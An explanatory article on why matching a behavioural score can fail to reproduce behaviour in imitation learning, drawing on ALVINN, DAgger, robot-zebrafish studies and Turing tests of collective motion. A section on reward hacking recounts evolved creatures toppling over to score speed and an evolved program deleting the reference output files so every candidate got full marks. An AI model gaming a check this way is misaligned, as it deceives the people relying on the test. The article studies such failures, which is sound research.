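# Proxy objectives for imitation: when matching a behavioural score fails to reproduce behaviour

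## What it means to imitate by optimising a score

Imitation learning means building an artificial agent that behaves like an animal, a person, a group or another machine. An engineer records the original's behaviour, chooses a score that measures how closely the agent matches it, and has a computer adjust the agent until the score stops improving. The score is a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity used in place of what the engineer wants. An agent can score very well and still behave quite differently from the original.

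Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes an early system of this kind, ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. It took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels as input and produced a steering direction. While a person drove, the network adjusted itself so that its steering for each image came closer to the person's. The person is the *target* and the network is the *imitator*. The rule that turns images into steering is the imitator's *controller*, or *policy*. A *trajectory* is a record of what either of them did, such as position, speed and steering angle at each step. A *behavioural score* is a number that expresses how similar their trajectories are on chosen measurements.

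*Behavioural cloning*, the method used for ALVINN, trains an imitator to predict the target's next action from recorded situations. Much of its appeal is that it turns imitation into an ordinary prediction problem. Another approach is to run the imitator, compute *summary statistics* such as the distribution of its speeds, and reduce the gap between those statistics and the target's. Engineers have used a score of this kind to evolve robot zebrafish. A third approach is to train a *discriminator*, a program that classifies trajectories as the target's or the imitator's, and reward the imitator when its trajectories are classified as the target's.

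### What "reproducing behaviour" can mean

If someone says that the van now drives like the person, they could mean that its trajectories have the same statistics, such as the same spread of speeds and average distance from the kerb. They could mean that it responds as the person would in every situation, including situations nobody recorded. Or they could mean that it steers by the same internal mechanism, using the same features of the road and weighting them the same way.

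Simulation researchers have long drawn a similar distinction. Troitzsch's *Validating Simulation Models* takes three kinds of validity from the simulation theorist Bernard Zeigler. A model has replicative validity if it matches data already collected from the real system, predictive validity if it matches data before anyone collects them, and structural validity if it also produces the behaviour in the way the real system does. These correspond only roughly to the three senses of imitation, since giving the same responses everywhere demands more than predictive validity, where new data may come from situations already covered.

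Troitzsch's own example shows that a simulation can reproduce a statistical pattern without reproducing the mechanism behind it. In the 1950s the grammar schools of Rhineland-Palatinate, a German state, had mostly male or mostly female staffs, and by the early 1970s the staffs were mixed. A simulation of about 150 schools reproduced the changing distribution quite well from three assumptions: men and women were equally likely to fill a vacancy overall, men stayed in post about twice as long, and a woman was more likely to join a school that already had more women. The simulation placed teachers using random numbers, which no ministry official did. The staffs actually became mixed because the pupils did, since most small towns could not afford separate schools for boys and girls.

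ALVINN is an example of a system with good statistics but the wrong responses. Pomerleau trained it on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch on the right. It drove well in the training direction but swerved from side to side in the other direction, because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

A behavioural score can at best test whether an imitator has the same statistics and the same responses as the system it imitates. The score is computed only from trajectories, so two controllers that respond identically to everything get the same score, even if they work differently inside. Testing for the same responses also requires putting the imitator into new situations and scoring it there.

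### Many controllers, one score

Let P be the distribution of trajectories that a controller produces in some set of surroundings, and Q the target's distribution. A behavioural score is then a function S(P), and when it compares summary statistics it can take the form

S(P) = −d(φ(P), φ(Q))

where φ reduces a distribution of trajectories to its summary statistics and d is a distance between two sets of them. The best possible value is zero. Every controller whose statistics equal the target's reaches it, and whatever φ throws away has no effect on S.

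Suppose an animal moves at one of two speeds and is observed for six steps. The sequences slow-slow-slow-fast-fast-fast and slow-fast-slow-fast-slow-fast have the same speed histogram, three slow and three fast, so a score that uses only the histogram gives them the same value. Yet the speed stays the same from one step to the next in 4 of 5 cases in the first sequence and in 0 of 5 in the second. Twenty different six-step sequences share this histogram. If φ also includes the count of unchanged steps, only two of the twenty still match the first sequence, namely that sequence itself and its reverse, fast-fast-fast-slow-slow-slow. Real trajectories have thousands of steps and many measurements, and nobody knows beforehand which extra statistics would be enough to tell different behaviours apart.

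One statistic comes close to leaving nothing out. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, work with the *occupancy measure* ρ(s, a), which records how often a controller meets situation s and takes action a there, with later steps counting for less. By an earlier theorem, only one controller has any given occupancy measure, and simple division recovers it:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′)

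where the sum runs over all actions a′. In the six-step example, call the current speed the situation and the next speed the action. "Slow, then slow" occurs twice in the sequence that bolts and never in the alternating one, so their occupancy measures already differ.

The theorem covers only controllers that respond to the current situation alone, and its formula divides zero by zero in situations the target never reached. Because recordings are also finite, most entries of the target's measured ρ in a large environment are zero simply for lack of data. Ho and Ermon point out that an imitator that matched this ρ exactly could never do anything unrecorded. Practitioners therefore use approximations, such as matching the average values of a few chosen features. This generally fails to recover the target unless someone has designed the features very carefully, since an imitator can match the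 target on all of them and still behave differently.

### Four ways to fail

The plainest failure is that the score leaves something out, as the speed histogram leaves out order.

A score that averages several components can also obscure a weak one. Suppose a score averages five similarities, each between 0 and 1. An imitator with 0.95 on four of them and 0.20 on the fifth gets 0.80, and so does an imitator with 0.80 on all five. If the fifth similarity compares how far fish keep from their neighbours, the first imitator is probably useless for studying shoals, even though its score equals the second's.

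Sometimes the behaviour with the best possible score is the wrong one, and then better optimisation makes the behaviour worse. Suppose drivers who meet a boulder steer 10 degrees left half the time and 10 degrees right the other half, and a controller is scored by its average squared error against them. Always steering left avoids the boulder but gives an error of (0 + 400) / 2 = 200. Steering straight ahead hits the boulder but gives an error of 100, the lowest any controller can achieve.

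The remaining failure is to measure the score only in recorded situations. Behavioural cloning is prone to this because it compares the imitator's actions with the target's in situations that the *target* reached. Such a comparison is an *open-loop test*, in which the imitator's actions don't affect what happens next. In a *closed-loop test*, the imitator's actions affect the situations it faces next.

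### Compounding error

Pomerleau recognised early that because a person steers down the middle of the road, recordings of their driving contain no examples of getting back there from the edge. When the network, ALVINN, eventually strays a little, it has no examples of how to recover. Pomerleau therefore had software shift and rotate each camera image into 14 further views, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres off its line or pointed up to 6 degrees away, and correct the steering direction for each. With these additions, ALVINN could train on about five minutes of a person's driving and then drive alone at up to 20 miles per hour.

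An imitator's small mistakes can carry it into situations absent from its data, where it makes more mistakes. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard arithmetic in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε be the chance of a mistake per step in situations from the recordings, and T the number of steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be Tε. But a mistake at any step can spoil every step after it, so the total can reach the order of T²ε, and for some tasks it does grow with the square of T. With one mistake per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, the expected number would be 0.1 if mistakes had no consequences, but compounding raises the ceiling to 10.

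Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), runs the imitator, asks the target what it would have done in each situation the imitator reached, adds the answers to the data, retrains, and repeats. The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the target takes over straight afterwards. When the target can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows linearly with T. When a single slip is fatal, u can be as large as T, and DAgger loses its advantage. DAgger also can't be used with targets that can't answer questions, such as fish.

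How much errors compound depends heavily on the assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a shortfall that grows with the square of the task's length, even if it may query the target. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) find slower growth for behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the imitator by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the target's actual action. If the target always does the same thing in the same situation, the shortfall grows only linearly with the task's length, and if the total reward at stake is fixed, it need not grow at all. This result requires that the target's rule be among those the imitator could learn, and that the imitator use one rule throughout. If it must learn a separate rule for each time step, the growth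 is quadratic again. When Foster and colleagues lengthened the task for a simulated walking robot and for an Atari game, the imitators did no worse.

Imitation errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or joint forces. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that an imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the recordings by a factor exponential in the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses two possible systems that the recordings are too few to tell apart. Any smooth, deterministic controller that imitates the target well on the recordings destabilises one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, a controller that did nothing ended up closer to the target than every trained imitator.

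That system was designed to be hard, and the walking robot of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, so exponential growth is a possibility to guard against but hardly the usual outcome. Simchowitz and colleagues find that it helps to commit to several actions at a time, to use controllers with richer randomness, or to collect recordings that spread widely enough around the target's usual path.

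Language models trained on a larger model's work show the drift too. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to repair software by imitating a larger one, and measured how far the two models' predictions diverged in situations that the small model's own actions had led to. Training on the larger model's recordings alone cut the divergence from about 0.27 to 0.10, but it rose to about 0.126 with further training. A version of DAgger kept it near 0.10. The small model solved 27.3% of a standard set of repair tasks when trained with DAgger, compared with 22.9% when trained on recordings alone.

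### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Proxy objectives also cause problems outside imitation. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people start optimising it. *Reward hacking* is the machine-learning version, in which an agent satisfies its objective as written without doing what the designers intended.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms achieving high scores in unintended ways. These algorithms keep and vary the candidates that do best on a *fitness function*, a score that the researcher writes. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would develop legs or crawl like snakes. Instead, evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that gained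 speed by falling over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before he began measuring its speed.

Researchers were evolving repairs to faulty programs and scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the ideal output, which they kept in text files. Programs throughout the population suddenly began getting perfect scores, though they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, so the test had nothing to compare outputs against and gave every candidate full marks.

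Sims had no recording of the gait he wanted, so he could only watch the creatures and judge that toppling was not it. In imitation, the wanted behaviour has been recorded, at least for some situations. Anyone who doubts a high score can therefore compute a statistic that the score left out, for both target and imitator, and measure the difference. For the two animals with the same histogram, the values were 4 of 5 and 0 of 5.

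## Robot fish evolved to match a biomimetic score

In 2018 Leo Cazenille, Nicolas Bredeche and José Halloy evolved neural networks to make simulated zebrafish swim like real ones. They gave each network a *biomimetism score*, which measured how closely the summary statistics of its simulated fish matched those of the real fish. Even with the best networks, the simulated fish sometimes swam in small circles, which the real fish didn't do.

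The long-term aim was a robot that could join a shoal. Biologists who study how fish influence one another want to change one signal at a time and watch the group react, and a robot that fish treat as one of their own would let them do this repeatedly. Most earlier robot fish either repeated a fixed pattern of movement or followed the centre of the shoal. In *How mimetic should a robotic fish be to socially integrate*, Cazenille, Collignon and colleagues (2018) object that real fish don't simply follow the centre, and that a robot that does can never start a movement of its own.

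Zebrafish are hard to imitate because they rarely swim in a stable, aligned school. Loose subgroups form and break up within seconds or minutes. The fish also like to swim along walls, a behaviour that most models of shoaling leave out.

### The fish and the network

The recordings came from ten groups of five adult zebrafish, 50 fish in all. Each group swam for 30 minutes in a square tank one metre wide while an overhead camera took 15 frames per second. Tracking software then extracted each fish's position from the video, giving 27,000 time steps per trial.

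A small neural network controlled each simulated fish. At every step the network received 20 numbers: the fish's own speed and turning rate, its distance and angle to the nearest wall, and, for each of the four other fish, the distance, angle, difference in heading and difference in speed. It output the changes in speed and turning rate for the next step.

*Modelling zebrafish collective behaviours with multilayer perceptrons optimised by evolutionary algorithms* (Cazenille, Bredeche and Halloy, 2018) used a network with 100 artificial neurons between the inputs and the outputs. *Automatic Calibration of Artificial Neural Networks for Zebrafish Collective Behaviours* (Cazenille, Bredeche and Halloy, 2019) used only 10, as a simple baseline for comparing search methods. Training a network means choosing the strengths of its connections. The larger network has about 20 × 100 + 100 × 2 = 2,200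 connections, and the smaller has about 220.

### How the score works

The 2019 score has four parts. Three compare histograms of the fish's speed, the distances between fish, and the group's alignment. The fourth compares maps of where in the tank the fish spend their time. Alignment is calculated by representing each fish's direction as an arrow of length 1, averaging the five arrows, and measuring the length of the result. It is 1 if all five fish swim in the same direction and close to 0 if their directions cancel out.

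For each part, the similarity between the simulated histogram X and the real one Y is

I(X, Y) = 1 − H(X, Y), with H(X, Y) = (1/√2) · √( Σᵢ (√Xᵢ − √Yᵢ)² )

where Xᵢ is the share of observations that fall in bin i. H is the *Hellinger distance*. It is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that don't overlap at all. The researchers preferred it to the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence because it gives the same answer whichever histogram comes first and can't grow without limit.

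Suppose real fish swim slowly half the time and fast half the time, while simulated fish swim slowly 80% of the time. Then H is about 0.23 and the similarity is about 0.77. If the simulated fish swam slowly 60% of the time, the similarity would be about 0.93.

The score is the geometric mean of the four similarities:

S = (I_speed × I_spacing × I_alignment × I_presence)^(1/4)

A geometric mean penalises a weak component more than an ordinary average does. It would give the imitator with four similarities of 0.95 and one of 0.20 about 0.70 instead of 0.80. The penalty is still mild. Component scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 have a geometric mean of about 0.735, the same as a controller that scores 0.735 on all four.

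Each histogram also pools data from a whole trial, so it loses the order of events. Papaspyros, Escobedo and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the long-term collective behaviour of fish pairs with deep learning*, point out that researchers often judge fish models on such instantaneous quantities, and that a model that does well over short timescales may do badly over long ones. Their tests include how far a fish typically moves in a given number of seconds.

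### Copying the next step or evolving the whole swim

The 2018 study compared three ways of training the network. The first was behavioural cloning, which Cazenille and colleagues call supervised learning. This training reduced the average squared error in the predicted changes of speed and turning rate.

The second was CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a widely used evolutionary algorithm. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) describes how it works. The algorithm draws a batch of random candidates from a bell-shaped cloud around its current best guess and scores them all. It then moves the centre of the cloud towards the best candidates, stretches the cloud in directions where recent moves have improved the score, and widens or narrows it. Here each candidate was a full set of connection strengths, and the search ran for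 500 batches of 120 candidates, or 60,000 evaluations. The fitness function was the biomimetism score, which at this stage included a fifth part for angular speed, the rate at which a fish turns.

The third method, NSGA-III, optimises several objectives at once. It favours candidates that no rival equals or beats on every objective, so a network with excellent alignment and mediocre spacing can survive alongside one with the opposite strengths. Cazenille and colleagues tried four sets of objectives, each including the overall score. One set added rewards for networks whose connections or behaviour differed from the rest of the population. Another added a reward for novelty, meaning behaviour far from anything in an archive of earlier candidates. The other two added component scores, either averaged in pairs or kept separate.

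Every method was tested in groups of five fish, of which one, three or five were simulated. Any others were replayed recordings of real fish, so they couldn't react to the simulated ones.

Behavioural cloning did worst. The researchers think this is because it considers each step without regard to the sequence of actions, and because its training method tends to settle on a poor solution too early. Averaging between conflicting actions and compounding error may also have contributed, but the comparison doesn't separate these causes. It also somewhat favoured the evolved networks, because evolution had optimised them for the score used to compare the methods, while the cloned network had been trained on a different objective.

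In groups of only simulated fish, CMA-ES achieved the best overall score and the best scores for spacing, speed and presence. NSGA-III with paired component scores achieved the best alignment. The version that optimised all four component scores separately had the lowest overall score of any evolutionary method. This is probably because, with five objectives, nearly every candidate is the best at something, so selection has little basis for choosing between them.

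An earlier trial had favoured NSGA-III. Cazenille, Bredeche and Halloy (2018), in *Evolutionary optimisation of neural network models for fish collective behaviours*, simulated one robot among four replayed fish. CMA-ES produced a robot that concentrated on following the group. It earned a high spacing score, but it swam faster than the fish, overshot them and circled back. NSGA-III, with its two diversity objectives, matched real fish better overall and seldom looped. In the later comparison, however, the NSGA-III fish looped most noticeably. Among other differences, the earlier experiment allowed only 18,000 evaluations, and its score used distance from the wall instead of a map of the tank. Multi-objective search sometimes avoided a solution that favoured one behaviour over the others, but its advantage didn't carry over to a modestly different task.

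### One simulated fish among four real ones

With only one simulated fish in the group, the evolved networks' overall scores didn't differ significantly from those of real groups, although alignment still didn't match that of real groups. With three or five simulated fish, every method scored significantly worse than real fish.

Part of the success with one simulated fish comes from the real fish included in the score. Five fish make ten pairs, and six of those pairs contain only real fish, so 60% of the data behind the spacing histogram is real. With three simulated fish, only one pair in ten is wholly real, and with five there are none. Cazenille and colleagues also warn that replayed fish pull the speed scores towards the real values.

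The replays also made the interaction one-way, since the simulated fish responded to its companions but could not scatter or attract them. This doesn't always make the task easier. Groups with three simulated fish scored worse on spacing than groups with five, probably because the two replayed companions never waited for the simulated fish or turned towards them, which made them hard to stay near. Live fish do react, and *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (Hocke, Gerken and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials with live guppies exposed faults in fish models that comparing recorded trajectories can miss.

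### Loops, corners and shaking

Plots of the simulated fish's paths showed problems that the overall score didn't. The simulated fish followed the walls, as real zebrafish do, but they also made small circular loops, often when turning round to catch up with the group. In groups with three or five simulated fish, some methods produced fish that spent too much time in the corners, even though the score took into account where fish were in the tank. A controller whose fish crowd into corners can make up the lost points by keeping realistic distances between fish. Cazenille and colleagues also warn that fish with realistic spacing may still be poorly aligned or follow the walls erratically.

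Two attempts to eliminate the loops through scoring failed. In the first trial, Cazenille and colleagues added alignment to an older version of the score because their simulated robots kept looping to catch up with the shoal. That score also included angular speed, but some of the robots still looped.

A histogram of angular speed may be the wrong statistic for detecting loops. A fish that turns 30 degrees left on each of 12 steps and then 30 degrees right on each of the next 12 swims two full circles. A fish that alternates between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right for 24 steps weaves forward. Their angular-speed histograms are identical, but counting how often consecutive turns go in the same direction would distinguish them.

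The network could also be part of the problem. The only information it had about its past movement was its latest speed and turning rate, so it couldn't directly detect that it was halfway round a circle. Cazenille and colleagues tried a network with internal memory in the first trial, and it scored about the same or slightly lower. They noted that its spacing scores varied a lot between trials, and suspected that the search had missed better connection strengths.

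### Why angular speed left the score

In 2019 Cazenille and colleagues dropped angular speed from the score to give the search fewer dimensions to cover. They chose angular speed because the evolved networks' values always looked like those of random networks.

Dropping angular speed makes sense for the search, because a component with nearly the same value for every candidate multiplies all the scores by nearly the same factor and does little to separate good networks from bad ones. But the near-constant value also means that evolution had made no progress on how the fish turn, and removing the measurement removed that failure from the reported score. A controller with 0.735 on the four-part score and, say, 0.4 on angular speed would get about 0.65 if all five parts counted. The 2018 and 2019 scores therefore aren't comparable.

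The researchers still plotted angular speed and distance from the nearest wall as a check separate from the score. The simulated fish kept a realistic distance from the walls, but their turning was still unrealistic.

### Searching for variety

The main change in 2019 was the search method. Cazenille and colleagues suspected that CMA-ES was converging on unbalanced trade-offs between the four components, so they used *quality-diversity search*, which looks for many good solutions that differ from one another.

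*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, the best-known algorithm of this kind. The user picks features of behaviour and divides the space of possible feature values into cells, and the algorithm keeps the best candidate found so far in each cell. A candidate competes only with others that behave similarly, so a mediocre but unusual one can survive and later lead to a better one.

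The trouble with a grid is that the number of cells explodes. With four features and 32 divisions of each, there would be 32⁴ = 1,048,576 cells, and 60,000 evaluations couldn't fill even 6% of them. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, solved this with a variant, CVT-MAP-Elites, in which the user fixes the number of cells in advance. It works like this:

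1. Scatter a large number of random points through the feature space, along with as many provisional cell centres as there will be cells. Assign each point to its nearest centre, move each centre to the average of its points, and repeat. The centres end up well spread out.
2. Generate some random controllers, simulate each one, and record its score and its features.
3. Place each controller in the cell with the nearest centre. If the cell already has an occupant, keep whichever scores higher.
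4. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its controller with small random changes, simulate the copy, and place it by the same rule. Repeat until the budget runs out.

For the fish, the features were the four behavioural measures in the score. The researchers used 32 cells and began with 6,000 random networks, then made 450 batches of 120 new ones. This gave a total of 60,000 evaluations, the same as for CMA-ES. They ran each method ten times.

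The best network from CVT-MAP-Elites scored 0.724, compared with 0.704 for CMA-ES. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant (p = 0.0227) but small, and tuning may account for some of it, since the researchers chose 32 cells because that gave the best results of the numbers they tried. The CVT-MAP-Elites networks were better at spacing and alignment and about equal on speed, but worse at being in the right parts of the tank. Both methods still scored below real fish.

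In the example trajectories, the CMA-ES fish shook slightly at regular intervals, while the CVT-MAP-Elites fish swam more smoothly. Both made small loops.

Even a perfect search might return a controller that loops, because the score can't detect looping that leaves its four histograms unchanged. The shaking did disappear, which counts in the new method's favour, but the score didn't measure shaking directly, so this was a lucky side effect that might not recur in a different run or tank.

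The algorithm's archive also did not separate looping from smooth swimming, because its cells were defined by the four measures already in the score. If a looping controller and a smooth one have similar features, they fall in the same cell, and the archive keeps only the one with the higher score. With a measure of looping as a feature, the archive could have kept smooth swimmers separately, even ones with slightly lower scores. The researchers suggest adding measures such as the curvature of the path, and trying larger networks or networks with memory.

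### What real fish score

A score of 0.724 is hard to interpret without a comparison to real fish. Cazenille and colleagues scored each of the ten real groups against the average of all ten. The scores varied widely because the groups contained different fish with different habits. In the 2018 analysis, speed and use of the tank varied more from group to group than alignment and spacing did. Real groups therefore score below 1. They also have a slight advantage over simulated groups, because each real group contributes a tenth of the average it is compared with.

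Because every group is compared with an average, an imitator can also score higher than real fish without behaving like any real group. If half the groups always swam right beside the wall and the other half always swam ten centimetres away from it, the averaged histogram would show 50% at each distance. Each real group would then have a similarity of only about 0.46 to the average, while an imitator that spent half its time at each distance would have a perfect similarity of 1. So beyond the level of real fish, a higher score needn't mean more realistic behaviour. The simulated zebrafish hadn't reached that level, so for them a higher score could still mean more realistic behaviour.

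Comparing real fish with other real fish can also provide a baseline. Papaspyros, Theraulaz and colleagues (2023) did this with rummy-nose tetras, a small schooling species, in *Quantifying the biomimicry gap in biohybrid robot-fish pairs*. They repeatedly split 14 experiments on pairs of fish into two random sets and measured the Hellinger distance between the sets, which averaged 0.10 over six measurements. Their formula leaves out the final square root, so this corresponds to a distance of about 0.32 on the zebrafish scale, or a similarity of about 0.68. The species, group size and measurements differ, so 0.68 isn't a target for zebrafish, but it shows that differences between real animals alone can produce similarities well below 1.

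### Robots in the tank

Cazenille and colleagues also put robots in with live zebrafish. A hand-built model, rather than the evolved networks, controlled these robots. It drew each new direction at random, with directions towards visible fish more likely. A small wheeled robot under the tank pulled a fish-shaped lure through the water with magnets. The tank had two rooms joined by a corridor, so the researchers could see whether the robot and the fish moved between rooms together.

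Cazenille and colleagues tested four versions of the robot, each in ten half-hour trials with groups of four fish. They averaged seven measures of similarity, covering speeds, spacing and the sizes of subgroups, into a social integration index. The full version, with a realistic lure, the fish model and fish-like bursts of movement, scored 0.860. Moving at constant speed lowered the index to 0.822, and replacing the lure with a plain black ellipsoid lowered it to 0.734.

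The remaining version moved around the rooms by random walk and still scored 0.810. Four of the five swimmers were real fish, so much of the data came from them whatever the robot did. The random walker scored higher than the full version on speed in the rooms, 0.739 to 0.706. The researchers postulated that the index measures how well the fish accept the robot. The order of the four versions is consistent with this, but the random walker's score, achieved while ignoring its companions, suggests that high values are easy to reach.

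The next step was to adjust the robot's model during the experiment, since each group of fish behaves differently and may change its habits over half an hour. In *How to Blend a Robot within a Group of Zebrafish*, Cazenille, Chemtob and colleagues (2018) did this with three 32-core computers. The first tracked the animals and steered the robot. Every 60 seconds, the second computed statistics from the previous two minutes of swimming, and the third refitted the model by running about 15 generations of NSGA-II, the predecessor of NSGA-III. Each round of evolution started from the previous round's final population.

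Over ten trials with four fish each, the average score rose from about 0.61 in the third minute to about 0.83 in the fifth, then stayed near 0.85. The robot was responsible for only part of the final score. The component for how much time the swimmers spent in each zone was high from the start and barely improved, perhaps because the rooms are much larger than the corridor. Every trial used recalibration, so there was no robot with a fixed model for comparison, and some of the rise could have come from the fish settling into a new tank.

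Recalibration is useful because it fits the robot to the group it is swimming with, but it does not change which statistics the score uses. Cazenille and colleagues acknowledge that their score lacked measures such as path curvature, and that experts still had to design the model's structure by hand. They suggest replacing the explicit similarity score with a discriminator trained to tell robot from fish.

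A robot can also be judged by how the fish respond to it. In *Strategies to modulate zebrafish collective dynamics with a closed-loop biomimetic robotic system* (2019), Chemtob, Cazenille and colleagues programmed a robot to lead fish from one room to the other. It waited until at least three of the four fish were in its room, then set off through the corridor. If fewer than three had followed within six seconds, it went back and tried again. In seven of ten groups the robot started more group moves than any fish did, and in the other three it came second. It led more often because it tried more often. Its success rate per attempt was similar to a fish's, even though zebrafish don't behave according to this rule.

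## Fish models that match the statistics, tested by viewers, live fish and a robot

In all-simulated groups, the evolved zebrafish networks fell short of real fish even on the score used to evolve them, so we can't tell from them whether a full match would have been enough to reproduce the behaviour. In *A Turing test for collective motion*, Herbert-Read, Romenskyy and Sumpter (2015) asked people to tell real fish from fish simulated by a model that did match its chosen statistics.

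They filmed schools of 10 to 60 Pacific blue-eyes, a small Australian fish, in a shallow round tank 76 cm across. In their *self-propelled particle model*, each fish is a moving point that adjusts its course to neighbours within a certain range. They compared the model with real schools on two statistics: *polarisation*, the alignment measure from the zebrafish score, and *nearest-neighbour distance*, the distance from each fish to the closest other fish.

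Fish about 13 mm long swam closer together and were better aligned than fish of about 7.5 mm. Changing a single parameter in the model, the range over which the fish perceive each other, reproduced this difference. With no further changes, the model also reproduced how the two statistics vary with group size.

Herbert-Read and colleagues instead turned the comparison into an online game. Each player saw six pairs of side-by-side animations of ten moving dots. In one animation the dots followed the tracks of real fish, in the other they followed the model, and the player had to choose the real school. Eighteen specialists in collective motion could tell the real schools from the simulated ones at their first attempt. The game was then played by 1,775 members of the public, counted by IP address.

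### What a score of zero means

A player who sees no difference between the schools has to guess, with a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right and the same chance of getting all six wrong. If every player had guessed, about 55 of the 1,775 would have scored 0 or 6. Many more did, and the whole distribution of scores was very unlikely under guessing (p < 0.0001).

A player who scores 0 has labelled every real school as simulated and every simulated school as real. A score of 0 is therefore as good evidence of a visible difference as a score of 6. The public could see that the schools differed but often didn't know which was real.

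The average score could have hidden this. If every player saw the difference but half mislabelled it, half would score 6 and half would score 0, giving an average of 3, the same as guessing.

When 119 of the players came back for a second game, they chose the real fish more often, and those who had favoured one kind of school tended, weakly, to favour it again (a correlation of 0.24). Players who got all six right could leave comments, and they commonly mentioned the spatial organisation of the groups and the smoothness of the paths. Neither of the fitted statistics measures smoothness, because both describe a single moment. Nearest-neighbour distance partly reflects how a group is arranged, but two schools of quite different shapes can have the same value. The modellers could therefore use the comments to choose two things to measure next.

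### Viewers who prefer the simulation

Webster and Amos (2020), in *A Turing test for crowds*, ran the same kind of experiment on people. The real crowds came from overhead recordings of the Forum, a hall at the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics. The simulated crowds came from the *social force model*, a standard model in which attractive and repulsive forces steer each walker around walls and other people. Each simulated crowd had the same number of people as the real one and the same pattern of entrances, exits and arrival times. Polarisation and nearest-neighbour distance were also close, and alignment differed by about 2%.

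A group of 384 students watched six pairs of films. If they had all been guessing, about 12 would have scored 0 or 6, but 154 did, 14 with all six right and 140 with all six wrong. The average was 1.6 out of 6. Another 156 students judged the same twelve films one at a time and averaged 4.47 out of 12, also worse than guessing.

The students' comments suggest why. Seventy-two mentioned abrupt or random changes of movement, which many took as a sign of simulation. Another 22 commented on avoidance, and many of these expected real people to keep clear of each other and simulated people to collide. In fact, the real people changed direction suddenly, passed close to one another and stood about in groups. The simulated people kept their distance and walked smoothly to their exits because the model makes them do so. Webster and Amos conclude that untrained viewers have an idealised picture of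 crowds. Their follow-up, *Crowd-Sourced Identification of Characteristics of Collective Human Motion*, describes simulated crowds as often statistically valid but lacking the noisy small-scale behaviour of real ones.

The simulation didn't match the real crowds' speed, however. In the clips used for calibration, real people averaged 1.17 metres per second, while simulated people averaged 1.63 because little got in their way. This difference could have helped the students sort the films into two groups. Webster and Amos doubt that it mattered, because the students who complained of rapid movement were talking about the real crowds. They also acknowledge that many of the students were computer scientists, who may have got their idea of a crowd from video games, though this is speculation.

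In both experiments, people were good at detecting a difference but unreliable at identifying which group was real. This matters if anyone uses their judgements to improve a model. Herbert-Read and colleagues suggest that players of their game could help to evolve a model's parameters. If an engineer did this for crowds, using the share of viewers who call a crowd real as the fitness function, Webster and Amos's simulation would already score higher than real pedestrians, and evolution would probably make it even tidier. The viewers' verdict would be another proxy objective that favours unrealistic behaviour.

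A better fitness function would reward a simulation when viewers can't sort the films consistently, whatever labels they use, so a score of 0 would count against the simulation as much as a score of 6. Webster and Amos would like to repeat their test with experts on crowds, who might get the labels right. The 18 fish specialists are an encouraging but small precedent.

### Live fish as judges

Human viewers may overlook things that matter to a fish and notice things that don't. *Simulating individual movement in fish* (Pike and Burman, 2023) therefore used three-spined sticklebacks as judges.

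They first tracked 60 sticklebacks for an hour each, recording positions in three dimensions ten times a second, and built a model of a fish swimming alone. At each step the model draws a random distance that is correlated with the previous one, so fast and slow spells last. It then draws a turn, which is usually smaller when the fish is moving fast.

In the test, a live fish in a small tank saw an animated stickleback on a screen at each end. It watched from a transparent cylinder for 30 seconds and could then swim to either one. One animation followed a section of a real fish's path, and the other followed a path simulated from the same fish's movement statistics. Pike and Burman recorded which screen the live fish approached first.

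The 32 fish showed no significant preference (p = 0.860, which implies a split of 17 to 15). Another 32 fish chose between the model's normal movement and a stilted version with the same average speed, in which the animated fish either stayed still or jumped 20 mm at each step. They preferred the normal movement (p = 0.002, or 25 to 7), so the sticklebacks were responding to how the animations moved, not only to how they looked.

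That control makes the first result more convincing, but 32 fish is a small sample for showing that two things are equivalent. Pike and Burman chose that sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, here a preference of about 74 to 26. They would probably have missed a preference of 60 to 40.

Fish may also be easy to fool. *The zebrafish subcortical social brain as a model for studying social behavior*, a review, describes an experiment in which a projected object made young zebrafish shoal just by moving in zebrafish-like bursts, without needing the shape or markings of a fish. If fish respond mainly to the rhythm of swimming, they can accept a model that gets much else wrong.

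The animated sticklebacks also did not respond to the live one. The test therefore covered how a stickleback swims alone, but not how it responds to other fish, which is what a model of shoaling is meant to reproduce.

### Different rules, similar movement

These human and fish judges all watched films that did not respond to them. A film is a poor test of interaction rules because quite different rules can produce the same collective movement. Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*, and respond by programming a robot with the rules and putting it among live fish.

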